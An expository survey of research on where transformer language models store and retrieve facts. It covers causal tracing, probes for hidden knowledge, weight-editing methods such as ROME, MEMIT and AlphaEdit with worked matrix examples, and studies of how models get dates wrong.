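In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on 17 models, testing each on 100 sentences it had completed correctly. In causal tracing, restoring early MLPs at the last token of the name had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention also had large effects. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models recall facts mainly through early attention.

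A second test didn't support this conclusion. The researchers restored a vector but kept either attention or the MLP at its noisy value in the layer where that part's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed.

| Model | Lost when attention stays noisy | Lost when the MLP stays noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
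| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, all four models depend mainly on MLPs. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the role of attention because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked. They rely more on a third test, in which they set five consecutive layers of attention or MLPs to zero at the last token of the name. In the Qwen-based models, removing early attention greatly reduced the number of subject-related tokens that the vector favoured.

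That result shows that early attention is important in these models, but not that it stores the facts. If attention has to assemble "Angela" and "Merkel" before an MLP can recognise the name, removing it would prevent recall even if every fact were in the MLPs. Choe and colleagues tested part of this explanation with single-token names, which need no assembly. The Qwen-based models still relied more on early attention than the GPT models did, so assembling the name can't be the only reason. Attention may still bring in other information from the prompt that the MLPs need.

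This also makes it less surprising that Yona and colleagues found their clearest MLP neurons in a Qwen model. Early attention could prepare the vector that an entity cell responds to, in which case both would be necessary.

It isn't clear that architecture causes the differences. Llama 3.2 3B also depended on early attention in the third test, while Llama 3.1 8B depended on early MLPs. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP sizes, numbers of attention heads, types of attention, tokenizers and vocabulary sizes, but none of these explained the pattern. Differences in training could be responsible.

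The route to a fact can vary with the type of model. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens in any order and can use text on both sides of a position, so the vector at "Merkel" can depend on "mother tongue" even if those words come after her name. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that the first attention layer of LLaDA-8B combines the name with the wording of the question. When they allowed the name's tokens to attend only to that wording, the layer kept 84% of its effect.

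Guo and colleagues also adapted causal tracing to this model, hiding the name instead of adding noise. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the answer, no single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together reached 0.78, and adding the first attention layer raised this to 0.94. Here too, retrieving a fact takes several layers together. The results also depend on how many layers are restored at once. Restoring ten at a time produced a second peak in the later layers, which disappeared when the researchers tested the layers one by one.

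### Right answers that the model doesn't write

Tracing studies mostly use facts that the model can recall. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models also hold facts that they fail to produce. They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers:

knowledge = pairs with the right answer ranked higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

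Suppose the candidates for Merkel's mother tongue are German, Polish, Russian and English. Pairing German with each wrong answer gives three pairs. If the model gives Polish a higher probability than German but ranks German above the other two, it gets two of the three pairs right and scores 2/3. If a probe of its internal vectors ranks German first, the probe scores 1, and the difference between the two scores counts as hidden knowledge.

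The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured each model's outward knowledge by the probability it gave each answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. They measured its internal knowledge with a linear probe, trained on about 2,000 other questions to judge from the model's vectors whether an answer was right.

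The probe ranked answers better than any of the outward measures in all three models. Its score was on average 40% higher in relative terms, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave a 12% relative improvement in accuracy over the model's usual answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that a further 40% improvement would be possible if the model generated the right answers that the probe would choose.

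These results support Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that models store more facts than they recall, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The probe was trained on labelled right and wrong answers, while the outward measures were not. In the 9% of cases, the right answer came from the dataset and all the wrong ones came from the model. A difference in style between the two could have helped the probe, although the study doesn't show that it did.

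Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it, as in the multiple-choice test of reversed facts. When the prompt contains "German", the probe may succeed using only a link from "German" to Merkel, even if the model has no usable link from Merkel to "German".

*Inside-Out* doesn't locate the step at which recall fails either. The model might not assemble the name properly, its MLPs might not add the right fact, or attention might select a different fact. To tell these apart, researchers would have to trace questions that the model gets wrong, but Geva, Hochman, Choe and their colleagues all selected prompts that the model gets right.

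## What editing a fact reveals about where it is stored

Tracing changes the vectors a model computes for one prompt but leaves the weights unchanged. Knowledge editing changes the weights, so it tests storage more directly. If a fact is stored in one place, changing that place should change the fact and whatever follows from it, without affecting any other facts.

Researchers mostly insert false facts, because a model that states a true fact after an edit may have been close to stating it already. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, for this purpose. In one example, they made GPT-2 XL describe the physicist Pierre Curie as working in medicine.

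### Rewriting one matrix

The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the second matrix of a single MLP. This matrix, W, maps a vector of neuron activations, the key k, to a value Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. On this view, an MLP stores Curie's field if W maps the key at the end of his name to a value from which later layers can produce "physics".

ROME needs a new matrix W′ that returns a chosen value v\* for Curie's key k\*. The old matrix returns Wk\*, so the output has to change by v\* − Wk\*. The simplest addition that does this is

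W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)·k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

When W′ multiplies k\*, the k\*ᵀk\* in the numerator and denominator cancel, leaving Wk\* + v\* − Wk\* = v\*. The matrix added to W is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. For any other key k, the edit adds the column v\* − Wk\* multiplied by k\*ᵀk / k\*ᵀk\*, the key's overlap with k\*. A key at right angles to k\* has no overlap and keeps its old value.

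Suppose keys and values each have only two numbers and W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1). The column is then (−1, 1), the row is (1, 0), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
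| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The third key belongs to a fact that nobody meant to change. Its value changes because the key overlaps with the edited one, just as Cara's birthplace interfered with Anna's in the associative memory.

The full version of ROME limits this damage by using statistics about other keys. Meng and colleagues collect keys from Wikipedia text as the columns of a matrix K and compute C = KKᵀ. They then look for the matrix that returns exactly v\* for k\* and otherwise keeps the total squared error on the old keys as small as possible. If W was already the best fit to the old values V, then WC = VKᵀ. The extra condition adds a term, so that W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ for some column Λ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

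W′ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The full version differs from the simple one only in replacing k\* with C⁻¹k\* in the row, which turns the edit away from directions shared by many other keys. In the example, if the key (0.6, 0.8) occurs ten times in the sampled text and (1, 0) occurs once, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The key (0.6, 0.8) now keeps its value, but the edit changes the value for (0, 1), a key that was missing from the sample and that the simple edit left alone, to (0.75, 0.25).

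ROME still has to choose k\* and v\*. For the key, the researchers place 50 short random texts before the name, one at a time, and average the neuron activations at the name's last token. For the value, they use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model predict "medicine" when the MLP outputs it, while keeping the predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" close to the original ones. They can use any vector that the later layers turn into the right word, without looking up how the model represents a field of work.

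### How far one edit reaches

CounterFact checks whether the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, for the original prompt and rewordings of it. It also includes prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training of one layer on the new statement.

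| Test | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer preferred, original prompt | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| New answer preferred, reworded prompts | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| Right answer preferred, similar subjects | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning inserted the new facts but also applied them to other subjects, whereas ROME mostly limited them to the intended subjects. After ROME edited a fact about Curie, the model still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before.

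The scores for reworded prompts are weak evidence about storage, because every rewording contains Curie's name, and the name supplies the key. The edited matrix returns roughly v\* whenever that key appears, so the edit should work for other wordings no matter where the model originally stored the fact. The new answer's average lead over the old one was also smaller for these prompts, at 62.7 percentage points compared with 97.9 for the original prompt.

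The test of similar subjects also has a gap, because it covers other people but not other facts about Curie. An edit that made the model get his birthplace wrong would not lower the score. Text that the model generates freely reveals some of these side effects. The edited GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit had clearly done more than swap one word for another, but both claims are false, and neither would follow even if Curie had worked in medicine. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new claims that have no basis.

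An edit can leave some statements that follow from it unchanged. According to Meng and colleagues, changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. This is because, in the formula, a prompt that starts from Seattle gives the MLP a different key, and the edit affects that key only as far as it overlaps with the key for the Space Needle. If the weights held the fact as a single record, one edit should be enough. ROME appears to change what the model retrieves from a name, and models learn facts in that same direction, from the name, in experiments on the reversal curse.

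Failures on more remote consequences are harder to interpret. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should say that visitors pay for tickets in euros, which requires it to retrieve the new city and then use it to retrieve the currency. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models often can't use a fact in the same run that retrieves it, even when nobody has edited it. A wrong answer about the currency could therefore mean that the edit missed part of what the model stores, or that the model retrieved Paris but couldn't use it to retrieve the currency. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask the same kind of question about unedited facts.

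### Thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and every edit to a layer changes the same matrix, so the unwanted changes to other keys add up. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and had begun to deteriorate by 32. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 50.2% of cases, about what chance would give.

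These figures come from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduces a method called MEMIT for inserting many facts together. MEMIT spreads each fact over several MLPs, in GPT-J those of layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, the researchers search for a vector at the last token of the name that would make the model give the new answer if it appeared after layer 8.
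2. They subtract the vector that the model currently has there, which gives the total change they need.
3. They edit layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change and recompute the vectors. Layer 4 then supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest.

Within each layer, one formula handles all the new facts:

Δ = R·K₁ᵀ·(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the changes needed in their values, and C₀ holds the statistics of the old keys, multiplied by a weight. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, but ROME requires the exact new value, while MEMIT allows some error on the new facts to reduce damage to the old ones.

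The two-number example shows the compromise. If the old keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each counted once, C₀ is the identity matrix. The edited key (1, 0) then returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the new value. In exchange, the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.3, 1.1), closer to its old value than the (0, 1.4) that the simple edit produced.

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompts were reworded. For similar subjects, it preferred the right answer in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5%. ROME put each fact into one layer and MEMIT spread it across six, yet both could make a model output it. Where an edit succeeds therefore depends at least partly on where researchers choose to make it.

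MEMIT did this in one large update. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) instead used it to edit GPT-J repeatedly, with a set of 2,000 facts. Performance declined gradually, over a much longer series of edits than with ROME, and a single edit was less likely to destabilise the whole model. The paper suggests that models store a fact in several layers, so forcing a new one into a single layer causes more instability. But smaller changes to each matrix would probably do less harm wherever the original facts were stored.

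A comparison of two probabilities can also miss severe damage. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the same 10,000 facts, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 99.4% of the time. But its fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped from 622 to 294, and they describe the result as a complete failure to generate text.

### Protecting the other keys

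*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to prevent edits from interfering with other stored facts. It removes from each edit Δ any part that acts on K₀, the matrix of keys for the facts to protect. Then Δ·K₀ = 0, so the edited matrix returns exactly the old value for each of those keys. AlphaEdit also adds a penalty for disturbing facts that earlier edits inserted.

In the two-number example, an edit leaves (0.6, 0.8) alone only if its row is at right angles to that key, as (1, −0.75) is. That edit is still possible, and it gives the same matrix as ROME did with its key statistics. But if (0, 1) must be protected as well, no edit will work, because no direction is at right angles to both keys. In general, an edit can leave all the old facts unchanged only if there are directions that their keys don't use.

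Real models have far more dimensions, but they also have far more facts. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, many more than the number of dimensions in a key. They find that hardly any direction is completely unused, so they also allow edits in directions where the sampled keys have very small components (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ of at most 0.01). Their proof that an edit can't affect the protected facts is exact only for directions with an eigenvalue of zero. The proof also doesn't apply to keys that point in directions the sample doesn't cover.

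The method nevertheless did much better than its predecessors in Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits, which the researchers made in successive batches.

| Method | New answer preferred | With reworded prompts | Right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

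The protection is limited, since AlphaEdit still lowered the score for similar subjects by more than 21 percentage points (last column). Their keys are the most likely to overlap with the edited keys, and many of these subjects may not have been in the Wikipedia sample.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiments with the published code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026). They got nearly the same probability scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives the share of inserted facts for which each model preferred the new answer.

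| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

After 5,000 edits, all four models did no better than a coin toss. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions, which would fit the example with two numbers. They can't explain GPT-J's recovery and leave open whether it is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

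GPT-J's low score at 5,000 edits is probably less reliable than its score at 10,000. The error margins imply that the later score, 97.8%, covers all 10,000 facts, so at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 must have worked at that point. If those were the same facts that scored 48.3% earlier, thousands of later edits about other subjects would have had to repair about half of them, and nothing in AlphaEdit's formula would do that. A fault in the run or the measurement at 5,000 edits seems more likely, at least for GPT-J.

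Other results still suggest that many edits do real damage. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J declined much less. AlphaEdit also seemed to fail on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, although it worked on Qwen 2.5. Gemma rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which AlphaEdit's calculations don't account for. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence because the test may not have measured the model's knowledge properly. In a basic check, the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost the same probability.

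Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores matched those in the original paper. The published code for generating text was flawed, and replacing it brought the consistency scores of the unedited models, but not the edited ones, close to the original results. The remaining problem could lie in the code or in the edits. Until someone settles this, a score of 99% shows that the new answer is more probable than the old one, not that the model would write it in a normal reply.

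### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over best to other wordings when made in the middle layers at the last token of the name, where tracing had also found the largest average effects. They took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored.

An agreement between averages can hide large differences between individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two methods fact by fact. They selected 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one through the MLP layers. Then they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, in separate trials at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

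score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Edits did not score higher at layers where the edited fact had a large tracing effect, although they should have if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

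ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure must therefore come from failures at the last layer, and scores so close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to predict. The high scores are the more striking result, because many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and ROME could still change them by editing almost any layer.

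Hase and colleagues also ran tests in which the scores varied more. They used ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they tried different goals, such as strengthening a fact or erasing it, where knowing its location should help most. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit was made with noise added to the subject's name, as in causal tracing. The overall result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, and scores based on reworded prompts and similar subjects.

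### Control without storage

An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact because the residual stream adds up the layers' outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several layers together give "Seattle" a five-point lead over "Paris" when the model reads about the Space Needle. An edit in another layer that adds nine points to "Paris" puts it ahead by four, even though the weights that favoured "Seattle" are unchanged. ROME searches for a value, v\*, that is strong enough to produce the new answer given whatever the other layers contribute.

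A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control an answer, but it doesn't show that the model stored the fact there or that the old fact is gone. Whether the old fact is gone matters to anyone who hopes to remove private or dangerous information by editing. Edits also leave a recognisable trace in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's change to identify the edited layer. This suggests that an inserted fact takes a different form from one the model learned in training.

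Defenders of the link between editing and storage can reply that location matters. Meng and colleagues found that edits at other tokens carried over less well to new wordings or spread to other subjects. When they edited attention in the late layers, the model repeated the new answer but didn't apply it more widely. If edits worked only by overriding, they should have worked about as well in these places. Hase and colleagues accept part of this argument. They credit tracing with revealing the role of the early and middle MLPs at the last token of the name, and note that ROME works better there than at other tokens.

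But this evidence is about the kind of component and the position in the prompt, and it applies to facts in general. The last token of the name is a good place to edit because the model first has the whole name there, which would be true whichever layers stored the fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where vectors carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Their results mean that successful edits can't confirm what tracing suggests about storage, but they don't prove that tracing is wrong.

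Hase and colleagues hypothesize that editing a fact works at so many layers because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They also see a difficulty with this hypothesis, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and freely swapping layers damages a model.

Hochman and colleagues propose a different explanation for why tracing and editing can point to different layers. They found that a model usually needs several layers to retrieve a fact and can often use a second route. If the vector at a name has to pass through several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

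It doesn't easily explain why edits worked at almost every layer of GPT-J, including layer 25 of 28. In the two models that Hochman and colleagues studied, the name needed no further processing after layer 5 or 8 on average. GPT-J may differ, but for the explanation to hold, nearly every layer would have to be a necessary step for nearly every fact. Edits in the later layers more probably override a result the model has already retrieved. Hochman and colleagues did no editing, but their method could help test the idea. Someone could edit the same facts in one model, at layers on and off each fact's path, and compare how well the two kinds of edit carry over to new questions.

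## Why models get dates wrong

Researchers have used recall tests, probes, interventions and edits to study how models handle dates, so dates are a good case for comparing what these methods find. Four different errors can look alike:

1. The model gives the wrong date for a fixed event. For example, it might say that the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born in 1894, when the right date is June 24, 1896.
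2. The model gives an outdated answer to a question whose answer changes. Asked in 2021 for Tom Brady's football team, it might name the New England Patriots, where he had spent 20 years, instead of the Tampa Bay Buccaneers, which he joined in 2020.
3. The model makes a mistake in calculating with dates. It might say that 10,000 days before April 5, 2025 was November 11, 1997, because it left out seven leap days. The right date is November 18.
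4. The model doesn't know today's date. In October 2026, it might say that the year is 2023.

### Dates of fixed events

The question about Racim comes from *SimpleQA Verified*. Its published scores combine all types of answer, so they don't show whether models do worse on dates than on names or places. Dates made up 32.8% of the answers in the original SimpleQA, and 119 questions asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. SimpleQA Verified has a smaller share of dates, partly so that a weakness on dates wouldn't distort a model's overall score.

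Even a breakdown by answer type would need careful interpretation, because dates are graded more strictly. The corrected set allows a margin of about 1% or 5% for most numbers above 50, so 8,333 counts as right when the true figure is 8,282. Dates get no margin, so 1894 is marked wrong for Racim.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* comes closest to comparing dates with other facts, using 557 questions based on Wikidata. Models were generally better at naming something than at giving its founding year, though the gap depended on how prominent it was. Among equally prominent subjects, founding years were easier than expected for academic journals and harder for towns. The paper's explanation is that a town's founding year typically appears in one history section, while most other mentions of the town, such as weather reports, leave it out. This is less convincing for journals, since a citation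 gives the year of the article, not the year the journal began.

A fairer test would compare how well models recall dates and places for the same people. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) has suitable data on 1,640 prominent people, with their dates and places of birth and death at several levels of precision.

How precise a date models are asked for greatly affects how often they get it right. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked six models to date major events from 1750 to 2023, using 3,000 events for each level of precision. They took the events from Wikipedia and removed any whose description contained a year.

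| Model | Year right | Month right | Full date right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Command R+ | 75.5% | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4% | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.9% | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 17.9% | 13.0% |

All the models did much better on years than on full dates. Jamba and Qwen did better on full dates than on months, which can't reflect knowledge alone, because anyone who knows the full date also knows the month. The choice of events, the prompts or the method of matching dates must have affected the scores. These models are also old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

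### Whether wrong years are near misses

Models appear to represent years in order. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported early evidence of this, and *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) confirmed and extended such findings. Heinzerling and Inui found directions in models' internal vectors that correlate strongly with numeric properties such as a person's year of birth. When they pushed the vectors along the birth-year direction, the model stated an earlier or later year, depending on which way and how hard they pushed. To illustrate with invented numbers, a small push might change 1896 to 1905, and a larger one might change it to 1930.

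If the model reads a year from an approximate position on such a scale, small inaccuracies should lead to near misses. The available data partly supports this. Llama 3.1 8B gave the exact year for 53% of the events that Wallat and colleagues used, and its other answers were mostly fairly close and tended to be too recent. But its worst answer was wrong by over 300 years, which put it outside the 273-year period that the events spanned.

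Near misses can also arise without an ordered scale. A model that has stored only the period in which an artist worked could guess a birth year in roughly the right decades. Tokenization could have a similar effect. OLMo 2 splits "2002" into "200" and "2", so if it gets only the second token wrong, the error is at most nine years. For an event in 1899, an ordered scale would make 1900 about as likely a mistake as 1898, whereas an error in the last token could produce 1898 but not 1900. Counting how often errors cross from one decade to the next would help to distinguish the effect of an ordered scale from that of tokenization.

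*Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025) reports that the most common error in two sets of questions about time was being off by exactly one. This is only indirect evidence about dates, because some of the questions are about durations, where a model can be off by one if it counts both the first and the last year.

Some evidence also suggests that errors are not mostly small. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) examines facts for which a model chose the right period over a wrong date in at least 95% of comparisons. In the few comparisons it got wrong, the wrong date was often far from the period in which the fact was true. If the model stored dates as approximate positions on a scale, it should mainly confuse neighbouring years.

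A model may also represent the order of events but fail to use it. When Wallat and colleagues asked which of two events came first, GPT-4 was right 53.5% of the time for events in the same year and 86.6% for events a century apart. Llama 3.1 stayed close to 50% however far apart the events were, although it could give the exact year for more than half of them. Models in the training experiments had similar difficulty comparing stored facts without writing them down first.

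### Outdated answers

*Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the Brady example to illustrate what it calls temporal inertia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text includes 100 articles about Brady's team for each of 20 years with the Patriots and one year with the Buccaneers. A model that reproduces these proportions will name the Patriots about 95% of the time when the question gives no date, even though it has also stored the newer answer.

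Earlier years can dominate training text even when it includes recent material. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases of the form "In [year]" in the data for OLMo 2, an open model whose training text runs to 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. These counts cover the years mentioned in the text, which may be earlier than the years when it was written.

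A model's knowledge can also be older than its stated cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated effective cutoffs for individual sources by testing models on versions of the same material from different dates. These often differed drastically from the reported cutoffs. For RedPajama 7B, whose training data ran to June 2023, the estimate was June 2019. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, they got May 2019 instead of the reported December 2023. Old copies of web pages in the training text could produce such a gap.

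Van Adrichem and colleagues treat these gaps as errors in estimating when the training data ends. Cheng and colleagues treat them as real, because a model can train on some text from 2023 and still learn mostly older versions of a source. The gap isn't always large. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok 4's answers about events remained good from early 2021 to late 2024 and then became much worse, while refusals rose sharply.

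A year in the question should help the model choose the right answer. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that make this choice. They compared prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" with prompts about facts that don't change, and found a few attention heads that mattered only for the prompts with years. They called these temporal heads and set their output to zero. The figures for facts are average probabilities of the right answer, and the figures for general questions are scores on a trivia test.

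| Model | Facts that change | Facts that don't change | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, two heads removed | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, one head removed | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, one head removed | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The effect is selective, but the models kept 73 to 88% of their original probability for facts that change, so temporal heads are not the only components that contribute to the choice.

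*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) finds two routes by which a year in the prompt affects the answer. The study tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid. If the year is changed to 2020, the answer is Juventus.

The year affects the answer by two routes. In the first, it changes the vector at Ronaldo's name. Copying this vector from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt raised Real Madrid's score and lowered Juventus's, but hardly changed the scores of his other teams. In the second, attention carries the year directly to the last position in the prompt, and MLPs in the upper layers use it to raise one team's score. The model used both routes for most questions.

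Niwa and colleagues also identified the attention heads whose attention to the name changed most with the year. Removing the information these heads took from the name changed only 2 to 5% of answers, compared with 8 to 12% for randomly chosen heads. This may not contradict the importance of temporal heads, because Park and colleagues switched off whole heads, which also removed any information the heads took directly from the year. Their heads could therefore matter because of what they take from the year, even if they contribute little through the name.

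Both groups explain how a model uses a year given in the prompt, so their results don't cover questions without one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) includes such questions, about facts that changed with Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. It has versions of each question without a date, with a date after the reform, and with an explicit mention of the reform. If a model gives the new answer only when the question mentions the reform, it has stored that answer but doesn't give it by default.

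### Calculating with dates

*Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) tests models with the question "What date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025?" It accepts two answers because the date can mean April 5 or May 4. Going back 27 years from April 5 takes 9,862 days, including seven leap days, and another 138 days lead to November 18, 1997. The model has to carry out these steps because it can't simply recall the answer.

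Accuracy on date calculations ranged from 23.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 64.7% for OLMo 2 7B. All ten models were much better at judging whether two differently written dates were the same, scoring 88 to 97%. Reading the date is therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty.

Tokenization could still make dates harder to get right. Llama 3 splits "10271606", meaning October 27, 1606, into "102", "716" and "06", none of which is the month, the day or the year. Bhatia and colleagues devised a fragmentation score that rises when tokens cut across these parts, when separators are lost or when the date is split into more tokens. Accuracy tended to be lower when fragmentation was higher, with correlations of −0.61 across time periods and −0.42 across date formats. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored 71.2% on dates written with slashes and 61.2% on dates written without separators.

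These correlations come from questions that require interpreting a date in a passage, so they are weak evidence about calculation. Familiarity could also explain part of the relation, because recent dates and standard formats are probably more common in training data. On the calculations, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 40.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 34.5%, even though Qwen's tokenizer had nearly twice the fragmentation score of Llama's.

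*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests calculation more directly and in several languages. The correlation between date fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa but only −0.17 in English, where fragmentation accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The paper suggests that models learn to reassemble split dates in languages with plenty of training text. So tokenization may be a serious obstacle in some languages but explain few of the errors in English.

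Questions with phrases such as "five years ago" combine calculation with recall. When Wallat and colleagues replaced years with such phrases, models failed 28 to 50% of the questions they had answered correctly before. The researchers calculated the phrases from the year each model gave as the current one, so errors about the current year can't explain the loss. The models could also work out which year was five years ago when asked only that, but they had trouble when they also had to use the year to recall a fact.

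### Not knowing today's date

Fixed weights can't keep track of the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to measure which year models treat as current. They asked models for the current year, and they compared the probabilities of past verbs (was, were) and present or future verbs (is, are, will) after phrases such as "In 1960 there". In the second method, the implied current year is the first one for which the present and future verbs were more probable.

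In 13 models without chat training, this implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The year a model states develops separately. Before chat training, the two OLMo 2 models gave years that averaged 2011 and 2016, although their training text ran to 2023. After chat training, both consistently answered 2023. The chat-training data largely determines this answer. When the researchers added 200 to every four-digit number in that data, the smaller model answered 2223.

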